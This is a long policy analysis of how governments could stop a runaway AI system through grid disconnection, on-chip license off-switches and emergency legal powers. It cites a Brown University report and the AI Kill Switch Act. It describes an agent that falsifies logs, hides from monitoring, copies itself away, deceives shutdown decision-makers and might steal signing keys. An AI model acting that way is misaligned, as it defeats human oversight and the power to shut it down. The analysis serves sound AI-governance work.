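Power plants must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If a large amount of demand disappears, the plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Operators can usually correct this. But if the rise is large enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which may leave the grid with too little power and cause a blackout.

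Gottlieb calls the 2024 event a near blackout, which may be too strong. The grid's frequency rose only from its normal 60 hertz to about 60.05, although operators had to step in to lower the voltage. The 2026 event involved a loss of demand two and a half times as large, equal to the output of three or four big nuclear reactors. An order that disconnected every large data center in a region at once could remove even more demand, and households and hospitals would suffer if the grid failed as a result.

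A planned cutoff could be much safer than an accidental one. The grid operator could disconnect sites in stages and reduce the output of power plants at the same time. Taking an hour or two to do this would add little delay at sites with a day or more of generator fuel, since they would keep running until it ran out. Sites without generators could go first, since cutting them off has an immediate effect. But somebody would need to prepare the sequence in advance, because a cutoff improvised during a crisis could repeat the 2026 event on a larger scale.

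### Existing curtailment rules

Curtailment means reducing a customer's use of grid electricity, usually during a shortage. Several American rules and proposals now apply it to data centers, and officials looking for a legal way to cut power to an AI system might try to use them.

Texas has the most developed law. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. It also applies after a site has opened, unlike the state's later pause on new connections. Sites that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders emergency outages. Before a shortage gets that bad, the operator can also have utilities tell sites with enough backup generation to reduce demand or switch to their generators.

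In August 2026, PJM proposed a similar procedure for its region, which has the most data centers. According to Slashdot's copy of a Reuters report, PJM would tell utilities to reduce data centers' demand, or move it to backup generators, before any households were cut off. It also proposed a registry of data centers' locations and power consumption. But Slashdot reports that PJM said it does not currently have the authority to curtail power to data centers and would need state governments' cooperation. PJM's territory includes all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so getting that cooperation could take a long time.

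The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is also considering "non-firm" service, which customers agree to have interrupted. Its orders of June 18, 2026, sought new options of this kind for large customers willing to limit their use of the grid. Broadband Breakfast's *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights* (2026) raises the question of whether data centers that serve many tenants, including banks and networks, could accept interruptions as easily as an AI training site might. An order to shut down a shared data center would face the same difficulty.

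In November 2026, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, sent FERC separate proposals on large computing sites. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) links the proposals to concern that sudden transfers of large loads make the grid less stable. After the July event, PJM had already been considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances. These standards would help prevent another accident like those in Virginia, but they wouldn't stop a utility from deliberately disconnecting a site.

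All these measures are meant to keep the grid reliable, which limits their use against an AI system. Curtailment is triggered by a shortage of electricity, but a takeoff could begin when power is plentiful. A data center can also comply fully by disconnecting from the grid and running on its generators, so an order under these rules might not stop any chips. The Texas law is still useful because it puts switching equipment in place that a later law could authorize officials to use for other reasons.

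### The Brown University report

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, concludes that if the United States decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the report on October 28, 2026.

The report treats cutting power as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and most costly.

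| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
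| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges or colocation operator | One connection is missed, or legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses compute abroad |

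According to the report, agents in tests have already shown signs that they can defeat the first two steps. The Hugging Face incident fits this description.

A state would only need the sixth step if the others failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the developer's own credentials and monitoring have been turned against it, or people don't agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI system could deliberately cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by giving them false monitoring data. Multiplying four small probabilities would therefore understate the risk of all four occurring together.

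In a scenario from the report, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials through the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

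If an AI agent went rogue, the authorities might know which building to shut down and still lack a quick way to do it. The report finds that if private companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, and that disconnecting a data center from the grid is at best a weak fallback. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid laws don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

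The report also warns that the agent may be hard to locate. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so an agent could be in many smaller, less visible places. The report excludes agents that can move to new machines faster than people can find them and issue an order, and accepts that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against them. It also criticizes current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

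This legal analysis is serious evidence against the fourth premise of the argument for emergency control, which requires both legal authority and a working mechanism. But no court has ruled on such a case. A president could also try to use general emergency statutes, and a judge might act unusually fast if hospitals were under attack.

The scenario also differs from a software intelligence explosion inside a major developer. The developer's main sites would be much easier to find, and its staff could stop the chips themselves. But a court order would be harder to justify against a developer that had broken no law. Colgan and colleagues think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency, so the law would probably delay them most while the danger was still in doubt. In a fast takeoff, that may be when a shutdown would help most.

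### The case for energy controls

Some people who work on AI safety are more optimistic about energy regulation. They accept that cutting the grid connection is a crude measure, and think regulation is mainly useful for getting information from operators before a data center is connected. A large data center needs a grid connection, and a utility can refuse one until the operator has supplied that information. Regulators could find out this way who will use the site, whether it will run frontier models, what other services depend on it, and how to shut it down, including its backup power.

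Québec already has rules of this kind for cryptocurrency mining. Its public utility, Hydro-Québec, charges a separate rate to sites with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment. With two hours' notice, it can require them to cut the demand covered by the rate to 5 percent of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. An operator that said it wanted power for something else faces different connection costs if the utility discovers mining within five years. A utility can therefore distinguish between types of computing and set different terms for each. But mining has a recognizable purpose and uses power steadily, and it could be much harder to tell from outside whether an AI cluster is doing dangerous research or serving customers.

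Energy controls may also fail for different reasons than software controls do. An AI agent that had taken over a developer's monitoring and credentials would still depend on fuel trucks, manually operated breakers and technicians. If it had to secure all of these before resisting a shutdown, it might have to wait, giving people more time to notice it. This argument is plausible for a system that needs a large data center but much weaker for one that could keep running on a few rented servers. It also assumes that the agent can't control the breakers and generators over a network.

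The Brown report is compatible with the case for energy controls because it describes officials' options under present law, while supporters of the controls describe what new rules could make possible. A connection agreement could, for instance, require the operator to shut down its servers and generators when a named authority orders it to, and to rehearse the shutdown every year. The authority would still need a way to enforce the order if the operator refused. New sites would be the easiest to cover because they need the utility's approval, but most of the chips that a state might have to stop in the next few years are going into buildings that already have power or permission to connect.

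## Switching chips off remotely

An on-chip off-switch is a mechanism in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions) that stops the chip unless somebody authorizes it to run, or once somebody sends a command to stop. It could work anywhere, including in an undeclared building, whereas a state can only cut a data center's power if it knows which building to disconnect. Engineers have published several designs, but no company has said it sells an AI chip with an off-switch.

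### Stop commands and expiring licenses

An owner can block a remote stop command by unplugging a network cable, and a cluster with no internet connection never receives it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. He instead proposes a deadman's switch, which lets a chip work only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, just as a train runs only while the driver holds down a handle.

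An offline license is a signed permission that lets a chip run for a limited time or number of operations before it must be renewed. The authority stops the chip by not renewing the license. An owner can't prevent this by disconnecting the chip, because the chip then can't receive a renewal.

Licensed chips also stop if officials still can't agree on what to do when the current license expires, whereas chips that depend on a stop command keep running until someone sends it. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because a service that licenses millions of chips would probably renew most licenses automatically, and somebody would still have to decide to stop the renewals.

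A state could use both. A command would stop connected chips within seconds, and expiry would stop the others later.

### Offline licensing step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes about the simplest version that could work.

1. **Identity.** Each chip has a unique device number, which its owner can read but can't easily change.
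2. **Request.** The owner sends the device numbers to a regulator, which may also ask who will use the chips, where and for what. An email would be enough, so the chips don't need an internet connection.
3. **Signature.** If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip with the device number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
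4. **Check.** The chip's firmware holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The chip tests the signature, compares the device number with its own, and rejects any license number that isn't higher than the last one it used. An owner therefore can't use a license twice or share it among chips.
5. **Counter.** The chip records the license as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
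6. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. It does no more computation until it finds one.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. An H100 typically runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license would last just under seven days.

The regulator learns nothing about what the chip is computing. It can refuse licenses to one developer and leave everyone else's chips running, which is more precise than cutting power to a whole region. But if several cloud customers share a chip, refusing its license stops it for all of them.

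### How license length sets the delay

Suppose every license lasts for a time *V* and chips renew at staggered moments, each just as its old license runs out. If the authority stops renewing, the share of chips still running after a time *t* is

1 − *t*/*V*.

With 24-hour licenses, the last chip stops after 24 hours and the average one after 12. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb for research on shrinking compute, those 24 hours would yield as much progress as about 14 hours with every chip running. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, that would equal about six days of progress at today's pace.

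Shorter licenses switch chips off sooner, but they make a failure of the licensing service more disruptive. Large online services do fail. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions an outage that disrupted Microsoft's email and office software worldwide in November.

| License length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Chips stopped by the end of a 6-hour outage |
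|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 4% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1% |

Owners could protect themselves from outages by renewing licenses early. If chips replaced a 24-hour license every 12 hours, an outage of less than 12 hours would stop none of them. But when the authority refused to renew, the average chip would have 18 hours left instead of 12. Petrie (2025) recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications, if necessary by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. This is sensible for ordinary use, but it would make a shutdown slow during a takeoff. A regulator could issue week-long licenses in normal times and switch to hourly ones after a warning, but the change would take up to a week to reach every chip.

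In the firmware design, an owner could delay the shutdown further by saving unused licenses to use after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licenses before sending more. In his later design, each license works only with a random number that the chip has just generated, so nobody can collect licenses in advance.

How long chips can run after renewals stop also depends on what the meter counts. The firmware design counts clock cycles, which pass even when a chip is doing little, and a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers down. The later design counts operations, so an operator who lost the right to renew could leave most chips idle and use up their allowances in turn. With 24-hour allowances, the operator could keep a tenth of the chips running at any one time for about five days. A license that expired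 on a fixed date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

### Four designs

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips. A dedicated security module on each chip would block it from operating unless its firmware and license were up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, as software companies do for some of their products. Tim Fist, a co-author of the report, told Wired that the same system could enforce conditions. For example, he suggested that a developer might be able to deploy a model only after it passed a safety test (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

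Petrie's firmware version replaces the new module with security features that some chips already have. It is quicker to introduce, but someone with physical access can defeat it more easily.

Petrie's embedded off-switches are much harder to defeat. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and each block would check its own license and control an essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100. The licensing service would have a heavy load, though. In Petrie's example of a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that renew twice a day, it would issue two billion licenses a day.

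Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, as an addition to AI chips that would help countries govern AI together. A separate "guarantee processor" would provide verifiable information about what the AI chip has done and will do (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*). According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the processor would sit inside a protective enclosure and monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, and several governments might have to approve each operating license. Nobody has worked out how much this monitoring would slow the chip down.

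| Design | Where the check happens | Can installed chips get it? | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS operating licenses | A security module on each chip | An early version, through firmware | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie's firmware version | Existing security features | Yes, if they have the right features | 3 to 12 months |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of blocks across the chip | No | Years, with a new chip generation |
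| FlexHEGs | A guarantee processor in an enclosure | No, for the full design | Several years for high security |

These are the designers' own estimates, and they assume the chip companies cooperate. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware controls and classed embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip whose license has expired drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. This may make a smuggled chip worthless, but in a takeoff, 1 percent of a large developer's compute could still run a very large research workforce. The chips would therefore have to stop completely.

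### How many parties must agree

If several governments hold keys, the number of signatures each license needs determines who can stop the chips. With *n* governments and *m* required signatures, the chips stop once

*n* − *m* + 1

governments refuse to sign. Suppose there are five governments. If a license needs all five signatures, any one government can shut everything down, and a thief has to steal five keys to forge a license. If a license needs three, it takes three refusals to stop the chips and three stolen keys to keep them running illegally.

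A high requirement makes an emergency stop easy and forgery hard. But it also lets one government threaten to shut down everyone's data centers, and a technical failure in one capital could shut them down by accident. Two rivals such as the United States and China could use the same arrangement to send each other regular "continue" messages.

### What a firmware update could do

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that in the best case a firmware update could add licensing to new and already sold chips within a year. A suitable chip has to reject firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, prevent a return to older firmware, and have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these requirements. Petrie found little public information about the security of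 AI chips, so it is unclear how many of the chips already sold could take such an update.

The secure memory may be too small for short licenses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. At one bit per license, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licenses that last about 18 days each to cover a five-year life. The chip could instead include a random number in each request for a new license. This would make daily or hourly licenses possible but require more communication.

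Someone also has to install the update. Governments could compel owners to do it, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few agreements could cover most of it. But a government can already contact those companies and ask them to shut down their chips. The switch inside the chip is meant for smugglers and the operators of hidden data centers, who have no reason to install the update.

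A retrofit could still help if a large developer refused to cooperate or lost control of its systems, because the regulator could stop the chips without relying on the developer's staff. The regulator would need to have the update in place before the emergency.

### How long chip turnover would take

The more secure designs need new chips, so their coverage would depend on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. If every chip that comes into use after a certain date has an off-switch, and the installed base doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months the share of compute with off-switches is

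1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

The table uses the earlier long-run doubling time of 9.1 months and ignores the retirement of old chips, which would raise coverage somewhat faster.

| Starting point | 50% of compute | 90% of compute | 99% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips already have off-switches | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Development takes 18 months | 2.3 years | 4 years | 6.5 years |
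| Development takes 4 years | 4.8 years | 6.5 years | 9 years |

This roughly agrees with an estimate Ansari cites, that deployment would be wide enough four years after development ends. The formula puts coverage at about 97 percent by then. The calculation assumes that every designer makes the change at once, including Huawei, which has no obvious reason to follow an American rule. Turnover would also take longer if growth in the installed base slowed.

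High percentages can also be misleading, because the older chips still exist after new ones outnumber them. If every new chip had an off-switch from the start of 2027, the chips sold before then would still amount to around 53 million H100-equivalents, according to the earlier projection. That is more than 500 times the upper end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model. Until those chips wore out, a state would have to stop them in some other way.

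### Tracking a chip and stopping it

Technology for location verification, which shows where a chip is, is much closer to use than technology for disablement, which stops the chip from working. News reports and political speeches often confuse the two.

The usual way to locate a chip is to have a server send it a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than a million dollars over several years.

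Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already reports the location of its chips. Customers install a program that reads data from their chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The program can't switch a chip off or change how it behaves (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors, probably less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

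A licensing system could combine location checks with remote shutoff by refusing to renew the license of any chip that can't prove it is in an approved place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that smuggled chips deactivate or limit themselves this way, but acknowledges that the method would reduce smuggling without being perfectly secure. The method also wouldn't help against a takeoff at an American developer, because the chips would be in an approved place. Location data alone would help a state find chips before an emergency, but the state would need another way to stop them.

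### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop chip smuggling and wouldn't require an off-switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version didn't require tracking technology or remote disablement, and it let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

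*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. Periodic audits of the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random because owners could otherwise prepare for them.

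The act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not affect those in the United States, where most AI compute is.

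Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, wants to go further. In 2025, PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* described his idea of preventing chips from starting up in restricted countries. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. Newsroom America reports that a chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. If the chip checked only then, the license couldn't stop it once it was running, so the license's usefulness in an emergency would depend heavily on whether the bill required regular renewal.

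Nvidia says its processors have no mechanism for remote shutdown, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) found no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. Intel has used the basic idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips and could probably write an update that stopped them, but their owners would have to install it.

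### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia opposed kill switches in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, which had built-in access for the authorities and turned out to have security flaws. He accepted that people can remotely lock a lost phone, but noted that the owner controls that feature.

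The CNAS report had already answered part of this by saying that licensing needs no secret monitoring and no "back door", meaning a hidden way into a device. The chip checks a signature, and its owner knows that it does. In Petrie's embedded design, a chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who examines it finds no secret to steal. A later CNAS primer (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones, as an example of a hardware control that protects customers.

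This is a good reply to the charge of spying, but somebody could still misuse the license system itself. A thief with the signing keys could keep unauthorized chips running forever. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the legitimate chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends storing backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions would make a disaster much less likely, but Reber is right that a world whose hospitals and banks depend on licensed chips would have a new way to fail.

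If a fast takeoff is very unlikely, a remote off switch could easily do more harm than good, by causing regular outages and giving hackers a permanent target. Those risks may be acceptable to someone who thinks a fast takeoff has at least a few percent chance of happening.

### Foreign governments and buyers

A government could also misuse an off-switch, for instance by threatening to disable an ally's chips during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement because many states would refuse to give another country that power. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

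China has already objected to chip features that do much less than a remote off switch. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. If foreign buyers believed that Washington could turn off their data centers, they might buy from Huawei or build their own chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

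CNAS argues that on-chip controls could increase exports. If the US government could switch off a chip that reached an unauthorized user, it might allow sales to countries it now restricts. The argument is strongest for buyers who would otherwise get no advanced chips, and weaker for Europe or India, which can already buy them without an off switch. China matters less to Nvidia's decision on these controls than it once did, since the company has told investors to expect no revenue from there.

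Nvidia's position on tracking has become more flexible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical talks that they could of course do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. His account is about tracking and doesn't cover whether the company would accept an off switch.

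### Tampering

The owner of a chip with a remote off-switch has a reason to disable the switch. CNAS warns that commercial security features aren't usually built to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to tampering among the main unsolved problems.

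The designers reply that an attacker has to succeed on thousands of chips to gain much, so a method that takes an expert a week per chip is useless for building a large cluster. Petrie intends his embedded design to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars, and treats a government working openly on its own chips as a harder case. No one has built the design yet, so these claims are untested.

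Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This works well for a treaty that lasts decades, but in a fast takeoff, evidence helps only if somebody sees it soon. If inspections were monthly and AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a developer could make up to 300 days' worth of progress at today's pace before an inspector found the tampering.

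Mistakes by the manufacturer could have the same effect as an attack. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then within weeks accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Petrie warns that one flawed firmware release could let owners bypass licensing indefinitely on any chip that accepts the firmware.

The attacker might also be the AI system the switch is meant to stop. OpenAI's agents have found previously unknown software flaws during security tests, so a more capable system might find one in the licensing firmware or steal the signing keys. Altering thousands of circuits inside each chip would be harder, because the system would need people or robots to do it.

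## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

An official who wants to refuse a chip license or cut off a data center needs legal authority, unless the owner agrees. No American law seems to expressly give anyone the power to order an AI system stopped. The Brown University report found that officials could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity in time. But Congress has given presidents broad emergency powers for other purposes, and government lawyers would probably start with those.

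### Emergency laws written for other purposes

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary respond to an electricity emergency by ordering temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of power, without notice or a hearing. An order can come the same day, as it did during the Texas freeze of February 2021, when the state's grid operator asked the Department of Energy for one. However, the section is about getting electricity to people and doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. Its list of possible emergencies ends with "other causes", which a determined secretary might stretch to cover a rogue AI system. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used the section to let the Texas operator call on data centers' backup generators, which would have left the chips running.

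Section 215A of the same act would fit better if an AI system attacked the grid itself. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the secretary can order measures to protect the grid, but this power would not help against a takeoff that did not involve an attack on the grid.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow directives that tell a company to stop making something or to stop using a facility. But the rules reserve allocation for cases where the government can't otherwise get the supplies it needs, and a takeoff isn't a supply shortage. Presidents have mostly used the act to get more of something. President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators in March 2020, two weeks after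 declaring a national emergency over Covid-19, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's models on its own terms. The act may be more useful for detecting a takeoff, since it also lets the government demand information from companies. The reporting rule in the revoked 2023 executive order on AI relied on this power.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block property and prohibit transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In 2022 the Treasury used the act to bar dealings with Russia's central bank four days after the invasion of Ukraine. The act would suit a case where a foreign company rented American chips for a dangerous project, but it fits poorly with a takeoff at an American developer because that threat is domestic. It also exempts "informational materials",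 and in September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop a ban on TikTok downloads hours before it was due to take effect. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, so judges may also be unwilling to find that it authorizes an AI shutdown.

Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to an internet off-switch. In a war or a threat of war, the president can close any facility for wire communication. In other national emergencies, the power covers only radio stations and some other transmitting devices. Franklin Roosevelt delegated his powers over radio to a wartime board three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no president has used the section to close parts of the internet. A lawyer could argue that a data center is a wire communication facility. But if a court allowed the president to close only the data center's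 connections, the chips inside could keep computing.

### The export order against Anthropic

Export control law is the only one of these powers that the US government has used to take a frontier model offline. The order of June 12, 2026, covered foreign nationals inside the United States because the law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and a second model from everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

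The government can impose export controls quickly, partly because Congress exempted them from much of the ordinary procedure for making rules and challenging them in court. But they don't stop a developer's own American staff from running the model. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treats the episode as a sign that Washington had no settled way of handling such cases.

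### Acting first and defending it in court later

A president might order a shutdown on a doubtful legal basis and let the courts decide afterward. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same 55 days after the seizure. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a 55-day shutdown would be a considerable success, because it would prevent as much progress as AI now makes in 550 days.

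A cloud provider might not obey a shutdown order right away. If it shut off thousands of customers on a weak legal basis, they could all sue, so its lawyers might advise it to wait for a judge to rule. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for following orders issued under it, so a president has some reason to invoke it even where it fits poorly.

A court can also order a shutdown. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. In urgent cases, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. But the plaintiff has to show a likely violation of law and imminent harm, and a private plaintiff normally has to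 post security for the defendant's losses. Four nonprofits could not cover the losses of five of the world's largest AI developers, so a judge would have to set the security far below those losses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026. The bill would create an explicit federal power to order a shutdown. Its two main provisions would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and allow the secretary of homeland security to order them to use it.

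The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, $100 million pays for

50 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second ≈ 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is slightly below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the revoked executive order. If the price of chips fell to $1 an hour, the same money would pay for 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department would have to update the bill's definitions every year, which might correct for this.

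The company must also operate the system, offer it to outside users, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A literal reading excludes a new model in its first year, because it has no earlier revenue. It also excludes a model used only inside the company that developed it, which is probably where a software intelligence explosion would begin. The department could close both gaps when it updates the definitions, but it would have to notice them before the emergency.

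An order requires a "covered incident" to have already occurred, outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
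- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

Only the second kind requires someone to have been harmed, so officials could act on fairly early signs. But none of the four kinds would apply if a developer deliberately set its AI systems to improve AI research and they did exactly that, however fast progress became. Anadolu Agency notes that the Hugging Face incident might not have triggered the bill either, because it arose during an evaluation. A court could decide that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of a structured test, but officials would have to argue this during the crisis.

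The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order a response proportionate to the incident. The order could range from slowing the system down, reducing its compute or disabling one capability to a full shutdown. The company would carry it out, and the government would get no access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm as soon as practicable that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify compliance through audits, technical data or inspections. Few other proposals are as clear about who is responsible for confirmation. But an order may achieve little if the company has lost control of its system, and the bill gives officials no power over the data center's landlord or utility.

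Ignoring an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The $20 million fine is about 15 times the daily revenue from the system for a company that only just meets the revenue test, but about 15 percent for one earning $50 billion a year. A company close to superintelligence might be willing to pay that. The fines also require notice and a hearing. The Justice Department could ask a judge to enforce an order, which would probably be a stronger threat.

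### Arguments for and against the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that current law does not require developers to have a working off-switch or give the government a clear way to make them use it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. In the same release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects developers with good controls to win customers.

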